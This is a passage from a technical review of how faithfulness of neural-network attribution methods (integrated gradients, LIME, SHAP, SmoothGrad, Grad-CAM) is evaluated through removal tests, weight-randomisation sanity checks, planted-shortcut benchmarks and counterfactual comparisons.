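No ranking beats A at deletion or B at insertion. A random order averages about 0.32 at deletion and 0.54 at insertion, so A does worse than chance at insertion and B does worse than chance at deletion. Deletion favours rankings that start with a part that is necessary for a high score, such as a wheel, while insertion favours rankings that start with a part that raises the score by itself, such as the handlebars.

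*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding et al., 2025) presents a theorem that a single attribution can be the best possible on ten metrics at once, including deletion and insertion. The proof requires an attribution for which removing a set of features with a larger total attribution always affects the output at least as much as removing a set with a smaller total. No such attribution exists for the bicycle. Removing only the right wheel lowers the score and removing only the saddle doesn't, so the wheel must have the larger attribution. But once the left wheel and the handlebars are gone, removing the saddle lowers the score and removing the right wheel doesn't, so the saddle must have the larger attribution.

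### Off-distribution images, ROAR and ROAD

A class score may also fall because the altered image is unlike the training data. The network may give "bicycle" a lower score when parts of a photograph are blacked out, even if those parts contain only background. The best deletion score could then go to the ranking that damages the image most. This complicates any comparison between integrated gradients (IG), which ranks single pixels, and LIME, which ranks patches, because scattered dots and solid blocks affect a network differently.

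The replacement colour matters even without this problem. For example, if the score is x1 + x2 and the two pixels have brightness 0.2 and 0.6, IG with a black baseline gives (0.2, 0.6), which is how much the score falls when each pixel turns black. Turning each pixel white instead changes the score by 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the same attribution ranks the pixels in the wrong order for this test.

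Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to address the problem that images with pixels removed differ from the network's training data. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures that network's accuracy. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy indicates that the removed pixels carried information the rest of the image lacks.

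However, the retrained network may rely on different features from the original. If the original recognised bicycles by their handlebars, a network retrained on images without handlebars can learn to use the saddle. Its accuracy would stay high even though the attribution was right about the original. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, since a bicycle-shaped hole is good evidence of a bicycle. According to the survey of earlier benchmarks in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ROAR's original comparison covered only gradient-based methods on convolutional networks, so it did not include LIME or SHAP.

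ROAD (remove and debias), from 2022, fills in the removed pixels and tests the original network without retraining it. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the removed area harder to see. Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD to score gradient and IG maps in their work on adversarial training. Unlike blacking out, filling can restore the evidence that the test was supposed to remove, because neighbouring pixels sometimes largely determine the missing one. Large filled areas also become smooth blurs, which, like black patches, are unusual in photographs.

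### Thirteen methods on eight image networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026) compares 13 attribution methods, including IG, SmoothGrad and LIME, on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven networks that use attention. The only version of SHAP it tests is GradientSHAP, so it provides no evidence about KernelSHAP, which can give different values.

One of its two measures of faithfulness is faithfulness correlation. The procedure picks a random set S of pixels, adds up their attributions, replaces the pixels and records the fall in the score. After repeating this for many sets, it computes

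FC = correlation between Σ φᵢ (over the pixels i in S) and f(x) − f(x without S)

A value of 1 would mean that the attributions predict the falls perfectly, up to scale. Averaged over images, the values ranged from −0.072 to 0.085 across all combinations of method and network. A statistical test found no evidence that some methods consistently ranked above others on this metric (p = 0.57).

The test was too weak to show whether the methods are equally faithful. Each random set contained 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, and changing so few scattered pixels usually has little effect on the score. Each correlation also came from only 20 sets. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23. The benchmark's correlations had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 across images, so the result for a single image looks just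 like noise. The paper limits its conclusion to these settings, which match the software's defaults except for the number of sets (100 by default).

The benchmark also took the absolute value of every attribution before scoring it, which handicaps methods that separate positive from negative evidence. For the score x1 − x2 at (1, 1), IG with a zero baseline gives (1, −1), which correctly predicts that removing x1 lowers the score and removing x2 raises it. Taking absolute values gives (1, 1), which incorrectly predicts that removing either input lowers the score by the same amount.

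The second measure, faithfulness estimate, removes pixels 448 at a time and correlates the attributions with the resulting changes. Differences between the methods came closer to statistical significance on this measure (p = 0.011, or 0.055 after correction for five metrics). The results depended on the network. SmoothGrad scored 0.107 on ResNet-50 and −0.328 on MaxViT, a transformer. IG scored higher than LIME on five of the eight networks, by as much as 0.47, and slightly lower on the other three.

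### Where the maps point and how stable they are

The benchmark also measured localisation, or how well a map picks out the object in the photograph. In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its brightest pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object. The boxes are large, so a random pixel falls inside one about 60% of the time. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods succeeded at least 92% of the time.

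These rankings carried over only weakly to other networks, with an average correlation of 0.35 between the rankings on any two networks (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Grad-CAM fell from 98% on ResNet-50 to 55% on the larger of two EfficientViT networks, which is below chance. LIME was steadier, scoring between 80% and 94% on every network. It beat IG on exactly the five networks where IG had the higher faithfulness estimate, so the two metrics rank these methods in opposite order on those networks.

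A stricter measure is the share of a map's total weight that falls inside the object's exact outline. Objects cover 18% of the average image, so a map with evenly spread weight would score 0.18. The benchmark computed this measure for only six of the 13 methods, leaving out IG, LIME and GradientSHAP. The best score among the six was 0.60, for Grad-CAM on MaxViT. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, compared with four in the pointing game.

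Neither localisation score measures faithfulness. If a network recognises wolves by snow, a faithful map puts its weight on the snow and scores badly. Networks that classify ordinary photographs well probably use the object much of the time, so localisation provides some indirect evidence of faithfulness, but nobody knows what share of its weight a correct map would place on the object.

The benchmark measured stability by adding slight noise to each image three times and recording the largest change in the map. SmoothGrad scored between 0.24 and 0.70 (lower is more stable), IG between 0.86 and 1.75, and LIME between 1.27 and 3.18. LIME was less stable than SmoothGrad on all eight networks and less stable than IG on seven. The most stable method overall, RISE, is also perturbation-based. It covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the score the network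 gives each masked image. Its maps were also among the most diffuse, and a good stability score does not show that a map is informative, since a map that never changed would score perfectly.

Speed gives the gradient methods a clearer advantage. An explanation took 0.02 seconds with SmoothGrad, 0.48 with IG and 1.49 with LIME.

### Overlap with the HiLRP study

Nishankar and colleagues reached the same conclusion about faithfulness correlation in their September 2026 HiLRP paper, which covers ten networks. This is not independent confirmation, because all four of them also wrote the August paper and the range is −0.072 to 0.085 in both. For the networks that appear in both papers, the pointing scores match for every shared method except GradientSHAP and AttnLRP.

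The August paper gives the number of images as 1,000 for every metric, but the September paper gives it as 100 for the full comparison. With a standard deviation of 0.23, an average over 1,000 images has a standard error of 0.007, so a value of 0.085 would be far too large to be chance. With 100 images, the standard error is 0.023, and chance could account for most of the range. In either case, no method was consistently ahead.

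The September paper adds a comparison with Shapley values. For 50 images on each of three transformers, Nishankar and colleagues estimated the Shapley values of image segments from 64 random orders of adding the segments, then compared the rankings. IG's rankings correlated with the Shapley rankings at only 0.19, 0.28 and 0.28. Grad-CAM's correlated at 0.52 and 0.45 on two of the networks but at 0.08 on EfficientViT. IG and Shapley values therefore disagree on trained networks as well as on the toy example min(x1, x2), although some of the gap on the trained networks must come from sampling error. The comparison can't show which is wrong, because it takes the Shapley values as the standard.

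Nishankar and colleagues recommend using this comparison instead of faithfulness correlation, and also checking that the attributions add up to the score. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods that satisfy completeness pass such a check automatically. The check is useful mainly for catching broken implementations.

### KernelSHAP, LIME and IG on the same networks

DeepFaith is one of the few studies to score KernelSHAP, LIME and IG side by side. Guo and colleagues tested them on photographs, retinal scans, film reviews and news articles. Each cell below gives the deletion score (lower is better) followed by the insertion score (higher is better).

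| Data and network | KernelSHAP | LIME | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 0.164 / 0.435 | 0.169 / 0.562 | 0.078 / 0.368 |
| Photographs, EfficientNet | 0.158 / 0.554 | 0.231 / 0.593 | 0.103 / 0.397 |
| Retinal scans, ResNet-50 | 0.343 / 0.734 | 0.320 / 0.931 | 0.250 / 0.692 |
| Retinal scans, EfficientNet | 0.303 / 0.403 | 0.364 / 0.841 | 0.259 / 0.347 |
| Retinal scans, DeiT (transformer) | 0.314 / 0.888 | 0.466 / 0.689 | 0.449 / 0.858 |
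| Film reviews, LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.508 / 0.913 | 0.551 / 0.890 | 0.167 / 0.832 |
| Film reviews, transformer | 0.655 / 0.819 | 0.638 / 0.817 | 0.307 / 0.766 |
| News, LSTM | 0.496 / 0.853 | 0.284 / 0.908 | 0.375 / 0.838 |
| News, transformer | 0.328 / 0.897 | 0.285 / 0.816 | 0.545 / 0.808 |

IG has the best deletion score in six of the nine rows and the worst insertion score in eight, so the two tests rank the methods differently, as they did with the bicycle. Which method leads overall depends on how the scores are combined. By the difference between insertion and deletion, LIME leads in four rows, KernelSHAP in three and IG in two. By average rank over all ten of the study's metrics, IG and KernelSHAP lead in four each and LIME in one.

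The settings were also unfair to two of the methods. Guo and colleagues gave LIME and KernelSHAP only ten altered inputs per explanation, where LIME typically uses about 1,000, while IG got 20 or 30 steps. Ten scores cannot determine separate values for the 196 patches of an image or the hundreds of words in a review. LIME and KernelSHAP would probably do better with normal settings, so the table is poor evidence that IG is ahead even at deletion. (Guo and colleagues also tested DeiT on photographs, but the detailed scores printed for it repeat those for EfficientNet on retinal scans, evidently by mistake.)

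Guo and colleagues ran the study mainly to promote their new method, a network trained to produce attributions directly. The training partly rewarded attributions that correlated with falls in the score, and the method had the best or joint-best average rank on every task. Several of the ten metrics measure much the same correlation, so this result shows that a network can learn to do well on removal tests. Separate evidence is needed to show whether its attributions are more faithful in any other sense.

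### Text classifiers

For text classifiers, researchers usually call the removal tests comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a film review scores 0.95 for "positive", 0.30 without "wonderful" and "engaging", and 0.90 with those two words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.05.

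*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies both measures to large language models with LIME and KernelSHAP, removing or keeping the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens and averaging over three random seeds. Using several cut-offs keeps the result from depending on a single arbitrary one, but the shortened inputs are still off-distribution. A classifier trained on whole sentences may behave unpredictably on a review reduced to "wonderful engaging".

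In DeepFaith's results for text, the best method depended more on the type of document than on the type of network. IG had by far the best deletion scores for film reviews on both networks, while LIME had the best for news articles on both. A developer who chose a method by deletion score, but tested only a film-review classifier, would pick the wrong method for news.

In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) compared IG and KernelSHAP on a DistilBERT model (a small transformer) trained to classify film reviews. IG highlighted words such as "wonderful", and its attributions were steadier and less noisy than KernelSHAP's. Kancharla judged the explanations by inspection and did not measure faithfulness, so the comparison mainly shows that IG's output matched what a reader would expect.

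### Steering a language model

Changing the network's internal activity instead of the text also avoids unnatural inputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a small classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 116 of these features and computed how much each one contributed to the classifier's output.

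They then steered GPT-2 by raising one feature at a time and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. SHAP and IG predicted the size of these effects almost equally well, with correlations of 0.279 and 0.278. Neither method predicted their direction, with correlations of −0.157 and −0.046 that did not differ significantly from zero. The SHAP variant was DeepSHAP, which uses backpropagation, so these results do not compare perturbation with gradients.

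The way Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the attributions partly explains why the attributions failed to predict direction. They also tested a linear classifier, for which SHAP and IG are identical. A feature's average attribution is then its weight times the difference between its average activity in the tested reviews and in the baseline reviews. Both sets of reviews come from the same collection, so this difference is close to zero and its sign depends largely on chance. The weights alone predicted direction with a correlation of 0.41. Attributions for individual reviews avoid the averaging. In a related test that switched features off, their correlations with direction were only 0.09 to 0.14, though this was much better than the −0.16 to −0.44 for the averaged attributions.

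In addition, the attributions explained the small classifier, whereas steering changed GPT-2 itself. A feature can help a classifier detect sentiment without much affecting GPT-2's next word, so a weak correlation does not prove that the attributions misdescribed the classifier. The experiment is a fairer test of whether someone could use these attributions to control GPT-2, and they worked poorly for that purpose.

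SHAP, IG and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects. The methods shared a classifier and similar baselines and could easily share errors too, so their agreement is less reassuring than developers sometimes assume.

### What a good score means

For the small network at (1, 3), the equal Shapley values (0.5, 0.5) do better on a test that sets one input at a time to zero, while IG's (1, 0) does better on a test that changes the inputs slightly. Each test measures how well an attribution predicts the response to one kind of change, so a method that computes its attributions from the same kind of change has an advantage.

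A developer who wants to know which parts of a scanned page a classifier can do without can choose the attribution method with the best deletion score on that classifier, measured with the kind of masking that will occur in practice. Removal tests can also expose a bad attribution, provided the developer both removes the region from the full image and restores it to an empty one. For example, removing the bicycle's handlebars has no effect because the saddle is still there, but restoring them to an empty image raises the score to 0.4. If a supposedly important region has no effect in either test, with several different fillings, the developer has good reason to distrust the map.

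Removal tests have not identified a generally more faithful method. The ranking of KernelSHAP, LIME and IG changes with the network, the data and the metric, and the most direct comparison used too few samples for two of them. On this evidence, SmoothGrad's advantages over LIME are speed and stability, and faithfulness is not a general reason to replace KernelSHAP or LIME with IG. More removal tests of the same design are unlikely to change that, because nobody knows what these trained networks rely on, whereas planting a known feature in the training data provides that information.

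## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers who control how a network gets its weights know something about what a faithful explanation should show. In the simplest case, the weights are random and the network has learned nothing. A map that explains what a trained network learned should look different for a network with random weights.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how saliency maps change as a network's weights are replaced with random numbers. They used Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Starting at the output, they randomized one layer or block after another until the whole network was random, and compared each new map with the original.

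Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but those from guided backpropagation stayed the same throughout. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

For integrated gradients (IG), the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the attributions. When they ignored the signs, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after they randomised several blocks, but with the signs kept, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

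With a black baseline, integrated gradients (IG) can highlight the same pixels for trained and random weights, because black pixels get zero attribution whatever the weights. For a linear score, IG gives pixel i the attribution wᵢxᵢ. Suppose four pixels have brightness (0, 0, 0.8, 1). Trained weights of (2, −1, 1, 2) give attributions of (0, 0, 0.8, 2), and random weights of (1, 3, −2, −1) give (0, 0, −1.6, −1). If the signs are ignored, both maps highlight the last two pixels.

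In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that IG's rank correlation on an Inception network was close to zero once the last layer was random. DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant responded to randomisation too. IG therefore passes the sanity check if users look at signed values, but many heatmaps show only absolute values.

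Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The gradient maps changed again, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

### The dispute over randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the results of the randomisation test contradicted those of removal tests. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient and IG under randomisation, but clearly better when they blurred the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the score fell. They gave two reasons why the randomisation ranking can mislead.

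One problem is that noise can raise a method's score. A map of random dots, redrawn each time, has nothing in common with its previous version, so it scores almost perfectly while explaining nothing. Plain gradients are noisy, and the test can't separate this noise from a real response to the weights.

Randomising a network's top layers leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, no layer above them can. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit receives ten activations of 3 and ten of 1 through random weights, and the larger ones add up to a positive contribution. The smaller ones then contribute more only about 10% of the time. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals past the randomised weights. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the class scores before and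 after were still correlated, so a faithful attribution map should also stay similar.

They concluded that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. This correction is fair, but some doubt remains about guided backpropagation, because Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps didn't change even when every layer was random.

The choice of images may explain more of that failure, because a photograph with a single object has little else for a map to highlight. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) combined two objects in each image and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network.

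The result also depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a small vision transformer, full randomisation lowered the cosine similarity of IG's maps to 0.628, while the similarity for RISE, a perturbation-based method, stayed close to 1. RISE's ranking of patches did change, so the high similarity does not by itself mean that RISE failed the test. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1) have a similarity of 0.995 although they rank the two pixels in opposite order.

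*FedXCrop* (2026) used rank correlation to compare attribution maps before and after randomizing layers of a crop disease classifier. Grad-CAM's correlation with the original map fell to 0.39 when only the final classifier layer was random. SmoothGrad's was still 0.81 after the next block was randomized, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were random too. The study treats this as a partial failure, but by Binder and colleagues' argument, some of the persistence could be faithful because the lower layers had not yet changed.

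### Shortcuts planted in text

With a random network, researchers know only that a map should change, not what it should highlight. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts to specify which words a map should highlight. They inserted made-up words into copies of some short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and set the labels of those copies according to the words. In the easiest version, a single word determined the label. In a harder one, the word counted only if a second made-up word was also present. In another, the order of two words determined the label.

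They trained BERT and an LSTM on the mixed data, then measured the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top. The table gives averages over the three datasets, using the better settings for IG and LIME.

| Method | BERT: one word / word in context / ordered pair | LSTM: one word / word in context / ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of each word's gradient vector) | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.51 / 0.53 |
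| Gradient times input | 0.43 / 0.45 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.60 / 0.87 |
| IG | 0.80 / 0.57 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.78 / 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.78 / 0.77 |

On BERT, the plain gradient beat LIME, and LIME beat integrated gradients (IG). On the LSTM, LIME and IG did about equally well, and the gradient often found only one of two planted words. LIME was never far behind on single words, but no method was best on both networks. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP.

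Settings made as much difference as the choice of method. The gradient for a word is a vector, and software has to reduce it to one number. Averaging the vector's entries instead of taking its length cut the gradient's precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41 for single words in short reviews, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. For single words in long reviews, IG scored 0.99 with the mask token as its baseline and 0.28 with the padding token. In the Wikipedia comments, LIME found 67% of single planted words when it used 100 altered texts and 98% when it used 1,000.

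### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, who knew which words to look for, a developer with a new network usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, and trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50.

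To check whether a network used the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut. They then compared maps using a visual similarity score, where 1 means identical. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

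| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal networks on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it and the image contains it. But they also highlight it for a network that doesn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). Some of this highlighting may be faithful, since a tag can affect a score without changing the decision. Even so, a developer who treats a highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut will raise false alarms.

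The bottom row represents a developer who has only untagged images. The maps from the two networks differ considerably for every method except guided backpropagation. This difference is unlikely to warn the developer, because maps from two separately trained networks would probably differ anyway, and a developer with one network has nothing to compare its maps with. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

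Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned one of two groups about possible shortcuts. People who saw only predictions gave the network that relied on shortcuts a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3 in both groups, but the difference was statistically significant only in the group that received no warning. The maps seem to have made people more cautious without leading them to reject the network.

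The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept. The user must supply the concept, so TCAV can only confirm a tag the user already suspects. The experiment did not include LIME or SHAP. Students in the earlier LIME experiment with wolves and huskies had an easier task because the snow was visible in the pictures.

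*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on one scale, and argues that some types may reveal unsuspected shortcuts. Even so, a measure may detect differences between explanations that a developer would not notice.

### Synthetic images

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes containing three to ten geometric objects. A Relation Network answers questions about the scenes, such as what material the small cyan sphere is made of, and gets 98.2% of the simple questions right. The relevant object changes with the question, so a method that only traces outlines would highlight the wrong objects along with the right one. The table shows how much of each map's total weight falls on the relevant object and on all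 objects together.

| Method | Relevant object | All objects |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| IG | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The ranking of the methods is almost the reverse of that in the 2018 randomisation results. Guided backpropagation put most of its weight on the object the question was about, which it couldn't have done if its maps reflected only edges. Grad-CAM came last, largely because its grid is too coarse for small objects. When Arras and colleagues measured the fraction of the highest-ranked pixels that lay on the relevant object, Grad-CAM scored 0.17 on all images and 0.55 on those with large objects.

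These are best-case scores, because Arras and colleagues chose the settings that did best on the benchmark. IG scored 0.71 with a baseline in the average colour of the scenes, but 0.27 with a black baseline. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the noise level and number of copies that its inventors recommended. The comparison omitted LIME and SHAP.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) included LIME among the methods they tested in *FunnyBirds*. They generated 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They measured how much a part matters to a network by rendering the same bird without it and recording the fall in the network's score. They had also removed parts from many training images, so a bird without a beak was not off-distribution.

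In each cell below, the first number combines several checks on whether a method identifies the important parts without marking unimportant ones. The second is based on the rank correlation between the attributions and the measured falls, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.95 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.59 | 0.88 / 0.65 |
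| Grad-CAM | 0.91 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.91 / – | 0.86 / – | 0.90 / – |

LIME and IG identified the important parts about equally well. LIME has no second score because Hesse and colleagues used a version that only marks regions as important or unimportant. They entered the missing score as zero, which lowers LIME's overall score to about 0.3, so the overall score doesn't measure LIME's faithfulness.

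RISE ranked the parts better than IG on VGG16 and the transformer. It may have had an advantage because it also computes its attributions by hiding parts of the image. Even its best result, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be inaccurate or that one number per part may be too simple a description of the network.

### Whether the network uses the planted answer

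A network may learn a different rule from the one the designers intended. For example, if the intended rule is "accept if x1 is at least 2" but x1 and x2 are equal in all the training data, the network may learn to use x2 instead. A faithful attribution would then credit x2, and the benchmark would count it as an error.

Testing a network's behaviour is the most direct way to check that it uses the planted shortcut. Bastings and colleagues' networks classified at least 99.7% of new texts correctly when only the planted words determined the label, while networks trained without those words scored 50%, no better than chance. The rest of the text therefore couldn't have supplied the answer. Results were very similar on texts where the planted words contradicted the original label. Adebayo and colleagues used a switching test on X-rays for the same purpose. Neither check proves that the shortcut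 was the only influence on a particular decision, so a map that also highlights something else isn't necessarily wrong.

In CLEVR-XAI, the network might have recognised an object's shape from its shadow, which the benchmark counts as background. Arras and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. LRP scored 0.87 instead of 0.85, and IG scored 0.70 instead of 0.71, so shadows probably make little difference. In FunnyBirds, several subsets of parts may be enough to identify a species, and the benchmark compares the explanation with whichever sufficient subset matches it best.

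Some newer benchmarks rely more on assumptions about what the network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and assumes that the network uses the shapes. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that inserts a distinguishing pattern at a known position in a time series. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises tabular-data benchmarks that define the right answer without reference to the network, because the network may not follow the designers' rule.

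*AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains networks on 20-feature tables with labels generated by linear, sparse or interacting rules, and scores attributions against the rule. The networks classified about 92%, 85% and 84% of test cases correctly, respectively. Noise in the labels explains some of the errors, but the networks probably also learned somewhat different rules. The benchmark leaves out misclassified cases, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because a network can reach the right label for a different reason.

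The benchmark also computes the right answer for the nonlinear rules by multiplying the rule's derivative by the input. For the small network min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, this formula gives (1, 0). IG would therefore count as correct and the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5) as wrong, even if the network had learned the rule perfectly. The designers can tell which features matter from the rule, but they still have to choose how to divide the credit when features interact.

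## Computational comparisons of counterfactuals with attributions

A counterfactual doesn't divide credit among features, so the tests in the last two sections can't be applied to it directly. Researchers instead compare counterfactuals with attributions by using a counterfactual search to test the features that an attribution ranks highest, or by turning a set of counterfactuals into an attribution based on how often each feature changes. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) did both in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*.

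### Testing the top-ranked features

A feature's value is necessary for a decision if changing that feature alone can flip it. The value is sufficient if no change to the other features can flip it. To measure this over N inputs, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues request k different counterfactuals for each input and compute

necessity = (valid counterfactuals found by changing only this feature) / (k × N)

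sufficiency = (share found when every feature may change) − (share found when this feature stays fixed)

Suppose a small network scores applications as min(x1, x2) and rejects the application (1, 3) because approval requires a score of at least 2. The decision flips only if x1 rises, and raising x1 alone is enough, so x1 has necessity 1 and sufficiency 1, and x2 has 0 for both. The integrated gradients (IG) attribution of (1, 0) matches this ranking, while the Shapley values don't because they are equal. If approval instead requires a score of 4, both features have to rise. Each then has necessity 0 and sufficiency 1, but the attributions stay the same because they don't depend on the threshold.

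Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues tested LIME and KernelSHAP on 200 inputs from each of three income and credit datasets, using DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues to search for counterfactuals. On German credit data with 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three flipped the decision almost every time, although this meant changing 17 features instead of one. Sufficiency was close to zero on the German credit and income data because the searches nearly always found a counterfactual without changing the top feature.

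The third table, from LendingClub, includes a loan grade that the lender assigns using credit scores and other information. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. When one counterfactual was required, changing only LIME's top feature flipped almost every decision. Necessity fell as the number requested rose, partly because a grade with seven levels has only six alternatives, so changing it can't produce eight different counterfactuals.

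A correct attribution can score low on these tests. Suppose a classifier accepts anyone with at least five of ten qualifications, and an applicant has all ten. No single qualification is necessary or sufficient, so even a perfect attribution would score zero. The tests are more informative about how an attribution ranks features. Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity, as they should, but there were exceptions.

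One exception was a neural network that predicts hospital admission from 222 features. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26% of cases, LIME ranked the triage nurse's severity rating third, which was too low for explaining what would change the decision. SHAP's ranking had no such reversal. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) also found cases in geophysical data where the LIME or SHAP ranking didn't match the ranking by necessity or sufficiency.

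The necessity and sufficiency tests can also rank features differently. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applied both to the three features that language models cited as reasons for their answers. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 to 0.35 in one task and 0.38 to 0.87 in another, depending on the model. A developer therefore has to decide which property matters before using either test to choose an explanation.

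### Counting the features that change

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues' second approach scores a feature by the share of counterfactuals that change it. On the German credit data, the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of people the applicant supports were the two most important features by DiCE's counts for 98% of inputs, but LIME ranked them 13th and 18th. DiCE's counts correlated with LIME and SHAP at less than 0.25, and sometimes negatively.

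DiCE rewards variety among its counterfactuals, which can lead it to change features that other counterfactuals leave unchanged. The method of Wachter and colleagues has no such reward, and its counts of how often each feature changed agreed better with LIME and SHAP than with DiCE's counts. An importance score based on such counts therefore depends on the search method as well as the classifier.

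The choice of method could change an audit's verdict. For the hospital network, LIME gave little importance to demographic features such as race and gender, whereas SHAP and DiCE's counts ranked them higher. An auditor with only LIME's results might have seen no reason to investigate fairness.

### Whether importance weights explain decisions

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that attributions are the wrong format for explaining decisions. One of their examples has three yes/no features, all equal to 1, and the score

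A1 + A2 + 10 × A1 × A3 + 10 × A2 × A3

The system acts if the score is at least 1. For a score of 22 and a baseline of zero, Shapley values and integrated gradients (IG) both assign 6 to A1, 6 to A2 and 10 to A3. A3 has the largest value, yet it never affects the decision. If A1 or A2 is present, the score is at least 1, and if both are absent, the score is 0 whatever A3 is. Removing both A1 and A2 is the only counterfactual explanation.

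One fix is to attribute the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0, instead of the score. The Shapley values then become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly leaves out A3. Gradient methods can't use this fix because a yes/no decision changes only at the threshold, so its gradient is zero everywhere else.

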